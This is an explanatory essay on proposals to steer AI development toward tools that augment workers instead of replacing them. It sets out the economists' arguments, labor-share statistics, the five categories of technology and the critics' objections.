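# Steering AI Toward Workers: The Proposals and the Arguments Against Them

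## What does it mean to steer AI in favor of workers?

Steering AI in favor of workers means changing which AI tools developers build and employers adopt, so that more of them raise the value of human work and fewer simply replace it. The idea comes mainly from labor economists, and its best-known advocates are Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They argue that AI can develop in more than one direction, that companies left to themselves focus too much on replacing people, and that governments, companies and unions can change this. Critics dispute each of these claims.

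A school district buying AI can choose software that teaches, tests and grades, and then employ fewer teachers, or it can choose software that identifies where each pupil is stuck, so that teachers can give more individual help. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2023), in *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?*, worry that districts short of money will prefer the first kind because it appears to cut labor costs. Steering AI in favor of workers would mean anything that makes the second kind more likely to be chosen, such as a research grant, a tax reform, a purchasing rule or a clause in a union contract.

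### Tasks, jobs and pay

Economists who study automation usually start by dividing jobs into tasks, which are units of work that a person or a machine can perform. An electrician's tasks include finding a fault, pulling cable through a wall, explaining the bill and filling out the permit. Economists can divide a job finely or coarsely, but they need to divide it somehow because a machine may take over only part of it.

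Automation means transferring a task from people to machines or software. For example, switching equipment took over the work of telephone operators who connected calls by hand. Augmentation means using technology to help a person do a task better, or do one they couldn't do before. Acemoglu (2023) gave a US Senate committee the example of an electrician who diagnoses a rare problem with an AI tool that draws on similar cases. One product often does both. When a chatbot drafts the reply to a customer's complaint and an employee corrects it before sending, the software has automated the drafting and augmented the employee.

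A new task is work that did not exist until a technology created the need for it. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, give the examples of computer networks, fiber optic cable and lighting that responds to occupancy. Planning, installing and maintaining these systems takes skills that no electrician had in 1950. They distinguish such new work from growth in existing kinds of work. Amazon created over 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehouses and delivery, but the pay was low because the skills were already abundant or quick to learn.

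Labor demand is how much work employers want to hire at each wage. Suppose a restaurant wants 60 hours of dishwashing a week at $15 an hour and 45 hours at $20. After buying a better machine, it wants 20 hours at $15 and 15 at $20, so its demand for dishwashing labor has fallen. If the savings let it cut prices and fill more tables, it may want more cooks and waiters. Automation can therefore both lower and raise labor demand, and the net effect depends on how large the savings are and whether the work they create needs people.

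The labor share is the part of national income, or of an industry's value added, that goes to workers. Value added is what a firm earns from sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services. Suppose a bakery sells $500,000 of bread a year and buys $200,000 of supplies such as flour and electricity, which leaves value added of $300,000. If it pays its staff $180,000, the labor share is 60 percent. If a machine then replaces a baker who earned $45,000, and sales and purchases stay the same, the share drops to 45 percent. If the bakery later expands until its value added is $480,000 and its payroll is $216,000, the share is still 45 percent, but the staff as a group earns more than it did before the machine arrived. The labor share can therefore fall while total pay rises, and a good deal of argument about the statistics comes from confusing a falling share with falling pay.

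### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

Steering is one of several responses to the prospect that AI will displace workers. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts these responses into four groups.

Brakes slow automation to gain time, but they need not slow the use of AI in general. In 2025 Illinois prohibited replacing community college faculty and mental health professionals with AI, though it did not prohibit giving them better tools. Other states have followed a 2024 California law that requires human judgment when algorithms help make sensitive decisions, such as those about health insurance benefits.

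Brookings proposes "steers" to influence the choices of employers and workers. Some encourage employers to use AI in ways that improve jobs and help workers create more value. Others are aimed at workers, who might move toward skilled nursing or the building trades, which have chronic labor shortages and face less threat from automation. The economists use "steering" more narrowly, to mean changing the technology itself, so it doesn't cover a student's decision to pick nursing over bookkeeping, even if that decision may be a good one.

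Buffers soften the harm after it happens. Unemployment insurance is a familiar example. Wage insurance, a newer proposal, tops up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take a worse one. Brookings also counts retraining as a buffer, but warns that training alone does not produce good jobs. Shifts are deeper changes to the role of paid work or the ownership of what AI produces, such as a four-day week, a guaranteed income, or a public fund that would give everyone a stake in AI companies.

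Redistribution, meaning taxes and transfers that change incomes after the market has set them, appears among both the buffers and the shifts. Steering acts earlier and is meant to change what the market pays people by changing what employers need them for. A government could do both, and most advocates of steering would want it to keep a safety net.

Some measures fit more than one group. New York legislators have introduced bills that would tax companies for replacing workers, or withhold subsidies from companies that do. Brookings counts the bills as early attempts at steering, but such a tax would also slow automation, as a brake does. A useful test is whether a measure makes some other kind of tool more attractive. A penalty on automation steers only if inventors and employers respond by investing in tools that people can use. If they merely wait, the penalty acts as a brake.

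Steering also does not require opposing automation. Acemoglu and his coauthors say that automation is neither immoral nor undesirable in itself, and that it has made driving a car or measuring blood sugar easy for people who once could not have done it. They object to the balance between automation and other uses of technology. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar distinction within companies. Brookings cites his suggestion that it may be possible to steer them toward doing more with roughly the same number of people rather than doing the same with fewer, though he expects plenty of both.

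### From Licklider to "pro-worker AI"

In 1960 J.C.R. Licklider, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote of his hope for brains and machines "coupled together very tightly," in a partnership that "will think as no human brain has ever thought." Acemoglu and colleagues quote this passage and adopt its vision. Much of AI research tried instead to build machines that could match people and then surpass them. In an interview for Axios' *Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI*, Acemoglu said that the field "never got on board" with the alternatives. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has called the appeal of human-like machines the Turing Trap.

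Licklider was describing how to design a computer system, but Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo applied the idea to the whole economy in "The Wrong Kind of AI?", which they circulated as a working paper in 2019. They wrote that AI is a platform firms can use to automate existing tasks or create new ones, and that recent technology had tilted toward automation. They blamed this tilt for stagnant labor demand, a falling labor share, and slow productivity growth. The last point matters a great deal for the later debate because, if it is right, steering need not sacrifice growth for fairness, since the market's choice was bad for both.

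*Power and Progress*, which Acemoglu and Johnson published in 2023, extended the argument to a thousand years of history. The book is as much about power as about machinery: who gets to choose what a technology is for, and whether anyone else can make them share the gains. British weavers are a standard example. Their earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the 19th century as factories took over the trade, and the mills hired children and unmarried women for badly paid work. Wages in Britain eventually rose when railways, new manufacturing industries and offices needed people for new technical and clerical tasks, but this did little to help the weavers.

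In September 2023, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Acemoglu and colleagues turned the argument into a policy memo. They called for five federal measures, including equal taxation of labor and machines and limits on the surveillance of workers. They were fairly hopeful, because generative AI, which produces text and images, could give nurses, teachers and plumbers the information they need to do more expert work, and early experiments showed the largest gains among the least experienced workers.

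The February 2026 paper, written for the Hamilton Project at Brookings, is in one respect stricter than the 2023 memo. It defines pro-worker AI as AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. It distinguishes five categories of technology, and only the one that creates new tasks qualifies without reservation. A tool that lets a novice do an expert's work may lower the expert's pay, so the paper leaves open whether such a tool is pro-worker. The 2023 memo had treated this leveling up mostly as good news. The paper closes with nine policy directions. At the launch, the Hamilton Project reports, Johnson said "We are not currently on the pro-worker AI path," and Acemoglu warned against leaving the whole job to government.

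### What worries the proponents

Their fear is based on their reading of economic history. Between about 1870 and 1970, machines took over much of the work on American farms, while factories and offices created new tasks that paid better. After about 1970, according to the 2023 memo, automation continued at the same pace or faster, but new tasks were created more slowly, above all for people without a four-year college degree. New kinds of work still appeared. More than six in ten US workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that had not existed in 1940, according to research by Autor and others that the 2026 paper cites. But after 1980 much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial, while automation was eliminating production and clerical jobs. Many of the people who lost those jobs, or who would once have taken them, ended up in cleaning, security and food service.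 The proponents expect that, unless somebody intervenes, AI will continue to automate work without creating new work to replace it.

Acemoglu and colleagues see some of the damage in the labor share. In US manufacturing, it fell from 74 percent of value added in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016, according to figures they take from Acemoglu's own work. In the economy as a whole, it fell far less, from 58 to 52 percent of national income. The longer record gives them some hope, because the US labor share rose during the first eight decades of the 20th century despite heavy automation. Rich countries also have higher labor shares than poor ones. In 2020, the share was 60.5 percent of gross domestic product in Northern America and 51 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean. Automation alone would produce the opposite pattern. But the comparison across countries is weak evidence, because rich and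 poor economies differ in many ways besides technology.

More recent figures use a different measure, employee compensation (wages plus benefits) as a share of gross domestic income. Gross domestic income is all the income that production generates, including profits, rents and taxes on production. In the United States, the share was 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Because the measures differ, this figure can't be compared with the 46 percent for manufacturing or treated as the next point after 52. The official annual series, the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*, shows a peak of 58.4 percent in 1970 and currently puts 2025 at 50.9. If the share for all of 2026 is below 50 percent, it will be the first such year since 1929,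 when the share was 49.5.

The size of the decline also depends on the measure. Between 1981 and 2016 the compensation series fell from 56.6 to 53.2 percent, a little over half the drop that Acemoglu and his coauthors report for national income. A third measure has also fallen, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It is hard to doubt that the share has fallen, but less clear by how much and why.

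In a statement to the Senate, Acemoglu named automation as the most important cause of the rise in US inequality since 1980. Economists disagree about whether the fall in labor's share of income comes from automation, weaker bargaining power or changes in how businesses record income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). For example, a doctor who owns a practice and takes earnings as profit instead of salary lowers the measured share without any automation. AI might extend the decline, but it probably explains little of it so far. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, dates the recent productivity gains to before AI.

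Some think the alarm is entirely misplaced. In *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income*, Long (2026) finds that wages and salaries grew 68 percent between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2026, while corporate profits after tax grew 113 percent. Dividends and interest payments grew only 52 percent, because companies kept much of the extra profit to reinvest. This is a fair reason not to treat the labor share as a measure of how well workers live. It is less reassuring about who is getting richer, since profits that a company retains still belong to its shareholders.

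### Where the disagreements lie

Some critics think steering is unnecessary because productive tools lower prices and create jobs somewhere in the economy, and firms have every reason to choose the tools that work best. Others doubt that anyone could do it. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, the economist Joshua Gans says he finished the 2026 paper unsure that anybody knows what the term means, and officials will struggle to subsidize tools they cannot recognize. Steering could also do harm if taxes and rules turn firms away from profitable automation, or if established companies capture the program. Taxing those who gain from AI and compensating those who lose might then help workers more. It may also be too late to steer. Amodei has warned of disruption to "most existing jobs" within a few years. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that human expertise will stay valuable for a long time because a machine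 working alone must be nearly flawless, while an assistant need not be. How long depends on how soon AI becomes reliable enough to work without a human.

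## Which kinds of technology make workers' skills more valuable?

A school crossing guard in the United States typically earns about $40,000 a year and an air traffic controller about $145,000, though both are paid to prevent collisions. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the gap to the scarcity of expertise, meaning the know-how a particular task requires. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, while a controller needs years of classes and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship. Expertise is highly paid only if work with a market value requires it and few people have it. A new technology can change either condition, and the argument about which technologies help workers is mostly about which condition changes and for whom.

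### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

To show the difference, Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. About 161,000 people did this work in the United States in 2024, earning a median of $79,000. Certification requires specialized training and federal exams.

The Automator is a hypothetical hard hat with cameras, microphones and thermal sensors that gives the wearer step-by-step instructions. Its developers promise that "any kid with a screwdriver" can maintain a plane. The airline would still need workers, but they would no longer have to be trained, so it would stop paying for training. Mechanics' pay would fall even if the airline hired more of them.

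A trained mechanic uploads photographs, diagnostic data and notes to the Assistant, which suggests tests and repairs, fills in the paperwork and generates practice cases. All mechanics can take on rare faults they couldn't fix before. Novices also become experts sooner, so existing experts face more competition.

Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, first in a simulator and then on the job. Spaceflight companies need these skills and hardly anybody has them, so the newcomers face almost no competition. For this reason it is the only one of the three that the economists call unequivocally pro-worker. But the rockets created the new work. Liftoff spreads the expertise, much as the Assistant does among novices, and it is harmless to incumbents only because the example has almost none. The economists foresee that today's trainees may resent a "Liftoff II" that trains their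 competitors even faster. They say this worries them less, since most people dislike competition in practice.

### The five categories

These examples are based on a classification that sorts technologies into five categories by what they do to tasks. All five raise productivity, but they affect expertise and the labor share differently.

| Category | Example | Value of expertise | Labor share | Pro-worker? |
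|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-leveling | Device that reads blood oxygen | Up for entrants, often down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
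| New task-creating | Fiber optics, computer networks | Up | Up | Yes |

A labor-augmenting technology makes workers better at tasks they already do. An electrician with an electric cable stripper finishes sooner, but people and machines still divide the work as before, so labor's share of income hardly changes. Pay can rise or fall. If the price of an installation falls faster than the number of installations grows, electricians will earn less. A capital-augmenting technology makes a machine better at a task it already does, with similar effects. Acemoglu and colleagues add in an endnote that if machines became better at all tasks, work would shift from people to machines, somewhat as it does under automation. A general improvement in AI models may be closer to that case than to a better cable stripper.

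This ambiguity applies to the workers who use the tool. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, are more optimistic about labor as a whole. In their model, capital-augmenting technology always raises labor demand, and labor-augmenting technology raises it as long as σ > 1 − s, where s is the labor share and σ measures how readily producers substitute capital for labor when their relative costs change. With a labor share of 0.6, the threshold is 0.4, and their preferred estimate of σ is well above it at 0.8. A technology can therefore benefit workers as a whole without passing the 2026 paper's stricter test.

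Automation lowers the labor share of the industry that adopts it, because machines do tasks that people used to do. Its effect on expertise varies more than the table shows. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but resisted AI, which could supply the stories they are paid to write. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, found the same divide between bookkeepers and inventory clerks, who both lost routine tasks to computers. Bookkeepers mostly lost their easier tasks and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost harder tasks, such as checking stock against specifications, and kept the counting and shelving. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to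 $12.43.

The pattern held across 303 occupations. Pay tended to rise and employment to fall in occupations that lost their easy tasks, and the reverse happened in those that lost their hard ones. Autor and Thompson attribute this to changes in who can qualify for the remaining work, though they accept that bookkeeping may also have shrunk because demand for it was limited. Either way, automation made the remaining bookkeepers' expertise more valuable, while clerks gained almost a million jobs even though their expertise lost value.

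Expertise-leveling technology lets a less trained worker do what only a more trained one could do before. With a pulse oximeter, a medical technician can read a patient's blood oxygen in moments. Previously, one person drew the blood, another analyzed it, and a doctor or nurse interpreted the result. The technician becomes more useful, while the others' skills become less scarce and therefore less valuable, unless they can move on to harder cases. Labor's share of income may rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger.

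Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish two opposing effects of automation, a productivity effect that raises labor demand and a displacement effect that lowers it. New tasks also have a productivity effect, but they add a reinstatement effect by bringing people into work that did not exist before. Both effects raise labor demand, which is why such technology is called unambiguously pro-worker. But this holds only for new tasks that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention others, such as automated detection, but leave them out of the category. The claim is therefore partly true by definition, since a technology that created new tasks only for software wouldn't be counted.

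### Why mediocre automation is worse for wages

Dividing total pay and total output by the number of workers gives an identity that ties wages to the labor share and is true whatever theory one holds:

average wage = labor share × output per worker

Suppose an economy has a labor share of 0.60 and output of $100,000 per worker, so the average wage is $60,000. Automation then cuts the labor share to 0.57. If output per worker rises 2 percent, to $102,000, the average wage falls 3.1 percent, to $58,140. If output per worker rises 8 percent, the average wage rises 2.6 percent, to $61,560. Output per worker must rise about 5.3 percent to keep the average wage at $60,000.

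So-so automation displaces workers but raises productivity little, as in the 2 percent case. Acemoglu and Restrepo, who use the phrase "so-so technologies," give automated customer service as an example. It has displaced human agents, but most people consider it poor, so the gain in productivity was probably small.

The gain from automation depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker. Suppose a worker costs $20 an hour and software can do the job equally well. Software that costs $18 for an hour's work saves $2, while software that costs $2 saves $18. Both eliminate the same hour of paid labor, but the company can use the larger saving to cut prices or expand, and some of that money will end up paying for other people's work. Automation therefore does more good where labor is scarce and expensive. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this may be why it appears to have had better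 effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is aging quickly, than in the United States.

They conclude that so-so technologies threaten wages more than brilliant ones do. This is right if both displace the same amount of work, but a brilliant technology may displace much more. If the labor share in the illustration fell from 0.60 to 0.45, output per worker would have to rise by a third to keep the average wage unchanged.

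The average wage can also rise while workers as a group earn less. This may happen when automation leaves some people unemployed and raises output per remaining worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore work with the wage bill, the total employers pay for labor, which equals the labor share times total value added.

### Why a helpful tool can still cut jobs

A tool can reduce employment without automating anything. Suppose a better cable stripper lets electricians install 25 percent more in an hour. Suppose also that wages stay fixed, labor is the only cost, and competition forces firms to pass all the savings on to customers. Each installation then takes 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of the labor it used to take, so its price falls by 20 percent.

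The effect on employment depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy about 12 percent more installations, but each takes 20 percent less labor, so total hours fall by about 11 percent. With an elasticity of 2, customers buy about 56 percent more, and hours rise by 25 percent. If the elasticity is constant, hours are multiplied by 1.25 raised to the power (elasticity − 1), so they stay the same when the elasticity is 1.

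In this example, the labor share is 100 percent before and after because there are no other costs. The electricians still lose hours when demand is inelastic, and nobody could have predicted that loss from the tool's design alone.

The US textile, steel and auto industries have gone through both cases, according to two centuries of data in Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2019). At first, demand was so elastic that employment grew along with productivity. Once people had most of the cloth, steel and cars they wanted, further gains in productivity reduced the number of jobs. Bessen concludes that today's technologies may shrink some industries and expand others, which can force workers into disruptive moves even without mass unemployment. The same AI tool could help nurses, if patients want far more care than they get now, and hurt tax preparers, if people don't want more tax returns prepared.

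### How much new work has there been?

The case for new tasks relies heavily on the figure that six in ten US workers are in specialties that did not exist in 1940. The figure comes from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), which compared successive editions of an index that the Census Bureau uses to classify the job titles people write on their forms. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "Technician, fingernail" in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018.

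Some of the work counted as new already existed. The Census Bureau adds a job title when enough people report it, and "Sommelier" was added only in 2010, though restaurants had employed sommeliers long before. The researchers count the growth of such a niche as new work too. They also had no record of how many people held each title, so they estimated it. If 10 of the 200 titles in an occupation were new, they assumed that 5 percent of its workers held them.

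The same team later checked this method against a direct count in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), using job descriptions that workers wrote in a large annual census survey between 2011 and 2023. They found that 18.3 percent of workers held job titles introduced since 1970, while the older method gives about one in three. The direct count is deliberately cautious, and the older method is probably least accurate for the newest titles, which have had little time to attract workers, so its error for all titles introduced since 1940 may be smaller. Even so, six in ten is best treated as a rough estimate, and quite possibly a high one.

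The shift of new work toward professional and managerial jobs is easier to establish, because it appears with both methods. In 1950, more than four in ten people in new work had production or clerical jobs, near the middle of the pay scale. In the recent survey, more than four in ten were professionals or managers. Autor and colleagues found in the 2024 study that for people without a college education, new low-paid work in personal and health services made up for most of the decline in new mid-paid work after 1980.

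Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations to test whether technology creates new work or new work simply appears wherever business is good. They classed a patent as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, and as automation if it resembled the tasks its workers perform. A patented method of repairing fingernails counts as augmentation for nail technicians, while a wash-and-wear coat counts as automation for laundry workers. New job titles appeared where augmentation patents were concentrated, but automation patents did not predict them. Employment and total pay grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. These results held up when the researchers used breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to isolate the effect of technology, so the relationship is more than a correlation. This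 is the best evidence that the direction of invention matters for workers, although text similarity is a crude guide to what an invention does.

Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry accounts to estimate that between 1947 and 1987 automation reduced US labor demand by 0.48 percent a year, while new tasks increased it by 0.47 percent. For 1987 to 2017, their estimates were 0.70 percent and 0.35 percent. They inferred both effects from changes in industries' labor shares that wages and the cost of capital could not explain. Because they assumed competitive markets, their method would count a fall in labor's share caused by weaker unions or higher profit margins as automation.

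Their figures also show that the lost balance was only part of the problem. The wage bill per head of population grew by 2.5 percent a year in the earlier period and 1.33 percent in the later one, and weaker productivity growth accounts for nearly three-quarters of that slowdown. A policy that restored the balance but reduced productivity could easily leave workers worse off.

### Is scarce expertise what workers need?

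Gans thinks that the definition of pro-worker AI contradicts itself. A pro-worker tool is supposed to expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable, but expertise earns a premium because it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people a capability makes it less scarce. Gans compares expertise-leveling tools with education. Literate people did very well when few others could read and write, and then schools taught everyone. If leveling tools are not clearly pro-worker because they expose experts to competition, then universal schooling was not clearly pro-worker either, and Gans doubts that the economists who wrote the definition believe that.

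The contradiction is only partial, because pay depends on demand as well as supply. If spaceflight grows faster than the number of spacecraft mechanics, more people can learn the skill without mechanics' pay falling. Schooling ended the advantage of the literate few, but it also prepared people for the clerical jobs that offices were creating. But this means that a tool's effect on pay depends on how much customers will buy and how many people will learn to use it, and the developer controls neither.

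The newest evidence on wages partly supports Gans. In the 2026 study, Autor and colleagues compared similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county. Those with job titles introduced between 2000 and 2018 earned nearly 5 percent more than those with titles that existed by 1970. The premium was about 1.6 percent for titles from the 1980s and 1990s, and it had disappeared for titles from the 1970s. The researchers think the premium fades as more people learn the skill, though they can't rule out that demand for the older skills fell. People who take new kinds of jobs may also differ in ways the survey doesn't measure. If the researchers' explanation is right, new kinds of work keep expertise valuable only as long as more of them keep appearing.

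Acemoglu and colleagues concede much of this, writing that few technologies create only winners or only losers. Even the Automator would help pilots and cabin crews, whose planes would spend less time on the ground, and it would open mechanics' work to people who now have worse jobs. Their real example is ride-hailing, which made a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets unnecessary. The number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018. Their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average. Part of that fall may reflect newcomers who drive only a few hours a week, so it does not measure what established drivers lost. The economists decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker, but they acknowledge that the newcomers, who vastly outnumber the old drivers, preferred the work to their alternatives.

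By their definition that refusal is correct, since the drivers' expertise lost its value. It is harder to defend if "pro-worker" is supposed to mean good for workers. Someone who leaves a worse job to drive a taxi has gained because other drivers' expertise lost its value, and so has every worker who now pays less for a ride. The definition is about preserving the value of skills, which matters most to people who already have them.

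The distinction between inventions that automate work and inventions that create it holds up better for a whole economy than for a single tool. Over decades, automation has reduced the demand for human work and new tasks have restored it, and patent evidence suggests that different kinds of invention drive these two effects. It is reasonable to want more inventions that create work, especially for people without a degree, who have lost most from the shift since 1980. For one tool in one workplace, the effect depends on which tasks it removes, who can do the rest and how much more customers will buy, and some of this may be impossible to know until the tool is in use. Anyone designing a subsidy for pro-worker AI will also have to decide whether it is meant to help experienced workers or beginners.

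## Can anyone tell in advance which AI tools will help workers?

A government that wants to subsidize pro-worker AI has to choose projects before anyone knows how employers will use them. In an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2024), the economist Jason Furman, who advised President Obama, called it "entirely unrealistic" to develop AI that complements work without replacing it. He argued that economists already struggle to predict which effect an innovation will have.

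### One worker's automation, another's opportunity

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *Do we want less automation?*, argued that automating some tasks can augment labor elsewhere. They worked out the economics in a longer Brookings paper, *The Turing Transformation*, whose title is a response to Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap." In a Turing Transformation, AI takes over a task that requires a scarce skill, so many more people can do the rest of the job.

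One of their examples is medical diagnosis, perhaps the main skill that sets doctors apart from other medical staff. In 2021 the United States had 760,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons, with median pay above $200,000, and 3 million for registered nurses. Software that diagnoses patients automates that skill and could hold down doctors' pay. It could also let nurses, pharmacists and paramedics treat patients they now have to refer to a doctor.

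The paper's model has two tasks, and each is useless without the other:

output = min(task 1, task 2)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clinic visit is worth $100 and takes one hour of diagnosis and one hour of care. A doctor can do both. Two nurses can provide the care but cannot diagnose well enough for the clinic to hire them. All three work two hours and could earn $20 an hour elsewhere. The clinic therefore hires only the doctor, who completes one visit and earns between $40 and $100, depending on how well each side bargains. The nurses earn $40 each in other jobs.

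Then a company offers software that diagnoses a patient for $25. All three people can now spend both hours on care, enough time for six visits. But splitting the job between a person and a machine wastes 40 percent of the effort, so they complete 3.6. After paying for the software, the clinic has 3.6 × ($100 − $25) = $270 left. If clinics compete for staff until all of this goes to wages, each person earns $90. The nurses' pay has more than doubled, while the doctor may earn more or less than before. Their combined pay has risen from at most $180 to $270.

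The same software looks worse if everyone is already a doctor. Each doctor would then complete 1.2 visits, worth $90 after the cost of the software, compared with $100 for one visit without it. Clinics might never adopt the software, but they could still hold down doctors' pay by threatening to. Acemoglu's earlier version of the model had only skilled workers, which explains much of the difference between his conclusion and theirs.

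The good outcome also depends on prices. If the extra visits push the price down to $60, or if the software company raises its fee to $65, only $126 remains, or $42 each. The nurses then gain almost nothing and the doctor may lose more than half. The Brookings paper concedes that owners of AI might have enough market power to capture the gains.

The paper also gives examples of the reverse. Personal computers and the internet did things no human could do, which should make them augmenting technologies, yet they mostly raised the productivity of educated people and reduced middle-wage employment in clerical work and manufacturing. The three economists admit that many people would call computers automation, and they decline to say which label is right. This weakens the historical example but supports their claim that the labels are hard to apply.

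Their argument is a good reason not to fund every project labeled augmentation, but it doesn't show that the effects of technology are unpredictable. They end by suggesting that engineers identify the skills that earn outsized incomes and build machines that let many more people benefit from them, which is also a way of choosing a direction in advance. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson have since accepted part of the criticism by treating expertise-leveling tools as ambiguous in their 2026 classification. The two sides still disagree about whether the doctors' losses should count against the nurses' gains.

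### The record of predictions about work

*Navigating the Future of Work* (2024) contains separate essays by Brynjolfsson, Thierer and Acemoglu, who disagree about how much anyone can plan. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, thinks people can plan very little. He cites a 2012 review for the US Department of Defense, which checked over a thousand science and technology forecasts and found that about a third had come true. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. They rated insurance underwriters among the occupations most at risk, but the number of people employed as underwriters grew 16.4 percent over the following decade.

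Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Thierer says a coin flip would usually beat the forecasters, but that comparison only suits forecasts with two possible outcomes, and a forecast of what will be invented and when has many. He also contrasts McKinsey's 2015 estimate that 45 percent of work could be automated with its 2017 statement that less than 5 percent of occupations could be fully automated. The first figure refers to activities within jobs and the second to whole occupations, so both could be right. The forecasts were also mostly about how many jobs would disappear, which someone funding a diagnostic tool for nurses doesn't need to know.

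Thierer's argument about vocabulary is harder to answer. In 1969 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published a guide to future labor needs that mentioned none of the jobs personal computers and the internet would create, which nobody had words for yet. The title "data scientist" dates from about 2008, and US statistical agencies recognized the occupation only in 2018. By 2024, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, 246,000 people held the job, at median pay of $113,000. New tasks like these matter most to the case for pro-worker AI, but forecasters miss them. Officials can hardly recognize a tool that will create an occupation nobody has named, even if they may be able to recognize one that automates bookkeeping.

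The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that planners fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. The American Enterprise Institute's *De-Skilling the Knowledge Economy* (2025) applies this argument to AI and adds that rapid change may have made the economy even harder to understand in detail. But it holds that the outlines are becoming visible as companies deploy generative AI, and can help focus policy. Thierer's *Can We Predict the Jobs & Skills Needed for the AI Era?* (2023) warns that the risk of mistakes grows as public help for workers becomes more specific. On this view, a general training program is safer than one for, say, prompt engineers.

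*The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) gives a more formal reason for doubt. In its model, a worker has limited time and has to spend some of it supervising the AI. The tool is worth using only if an hour of supervision yields more value than an hour of the worker's own best effort. This depends on which tasks the tool does well, which the worker does badly, and which the job needs more of. For example, one programmer may write code quickly but document it slowly, while another in the same job does the opposite. A tool that writes documentation may help the first a great deal and the second not at all. It is therefore impossible to say definitely who will benefit without specifying both the worker and the job.

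The model also implies that use of a tool can jump. Near the point where a tool becomes worth supervising, a small improvement makes it useful for many more kinds of work, so a careful assessment of last year's tool may be a poor guide to this year's.

### What happened with real tools

The 2026 pro-worker paper gives five examples of tools already deployed, either as prototypes or in full use. One is an assistant that the electrical company Schneider Electric built for engineers and electricians. Engineers with graduate degrees used to read sensor data and help tickets from factories, write reports recommending repairs, and translate them for clients. The assistant now drafts and translates the reports, which engineers check and correct. It has reportedly halved the time a report takes.

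There are no data on wages. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the tool to raise demand for engineers and electricians, but acknowledge that it may also let more people do the work and increase competition among them. The time saved is consistent with either outcome. If an engineer spent 20 hours a week on reports and now spends 10, the company could give the engineer harder problems to solve or employ fewer engineers.

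Another of their tools, Empowerment Companion, helps custodial workers at a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest that employs people with disabilities. It reads work orders, prompts workers through their tasks, and can suggest a product for a stubborn grease stain and show a video of how to use it. It also checks by camera whether the job meets the contract and sends the worker back if it doesn't. Amazon manages its Flex delivery drivers through a phone app that hires, monitors and dismisses them. The economists guess that the two technologies differ little. They say the difference is in "intention rather than technology", with Empowerment Companion supporting the worker's autonomy and Flex enforcing central control. They cannot say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

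They are also tentative about a third tool, the AI search that the US patent office introduced in 2021. By June 2024, almost 80 percent of examiners had used it in some form. The same software makes examiners' expertise more valuable if it lets them make deeper comparisons with earlier inventions, but it may only save labor if it just lets them finish the same work sooner.

The best evidence on any of the five comes from food delivery in China. Couriers there often have to phone customers to find the right gate or get a door code, which is difficult for couriers who are deaf or hard of hearing. In mid-2022, one of the country's two main delivery platforms introduced a system that phones the customer and reads out the courier's chosen message in a natural-sounding voice.

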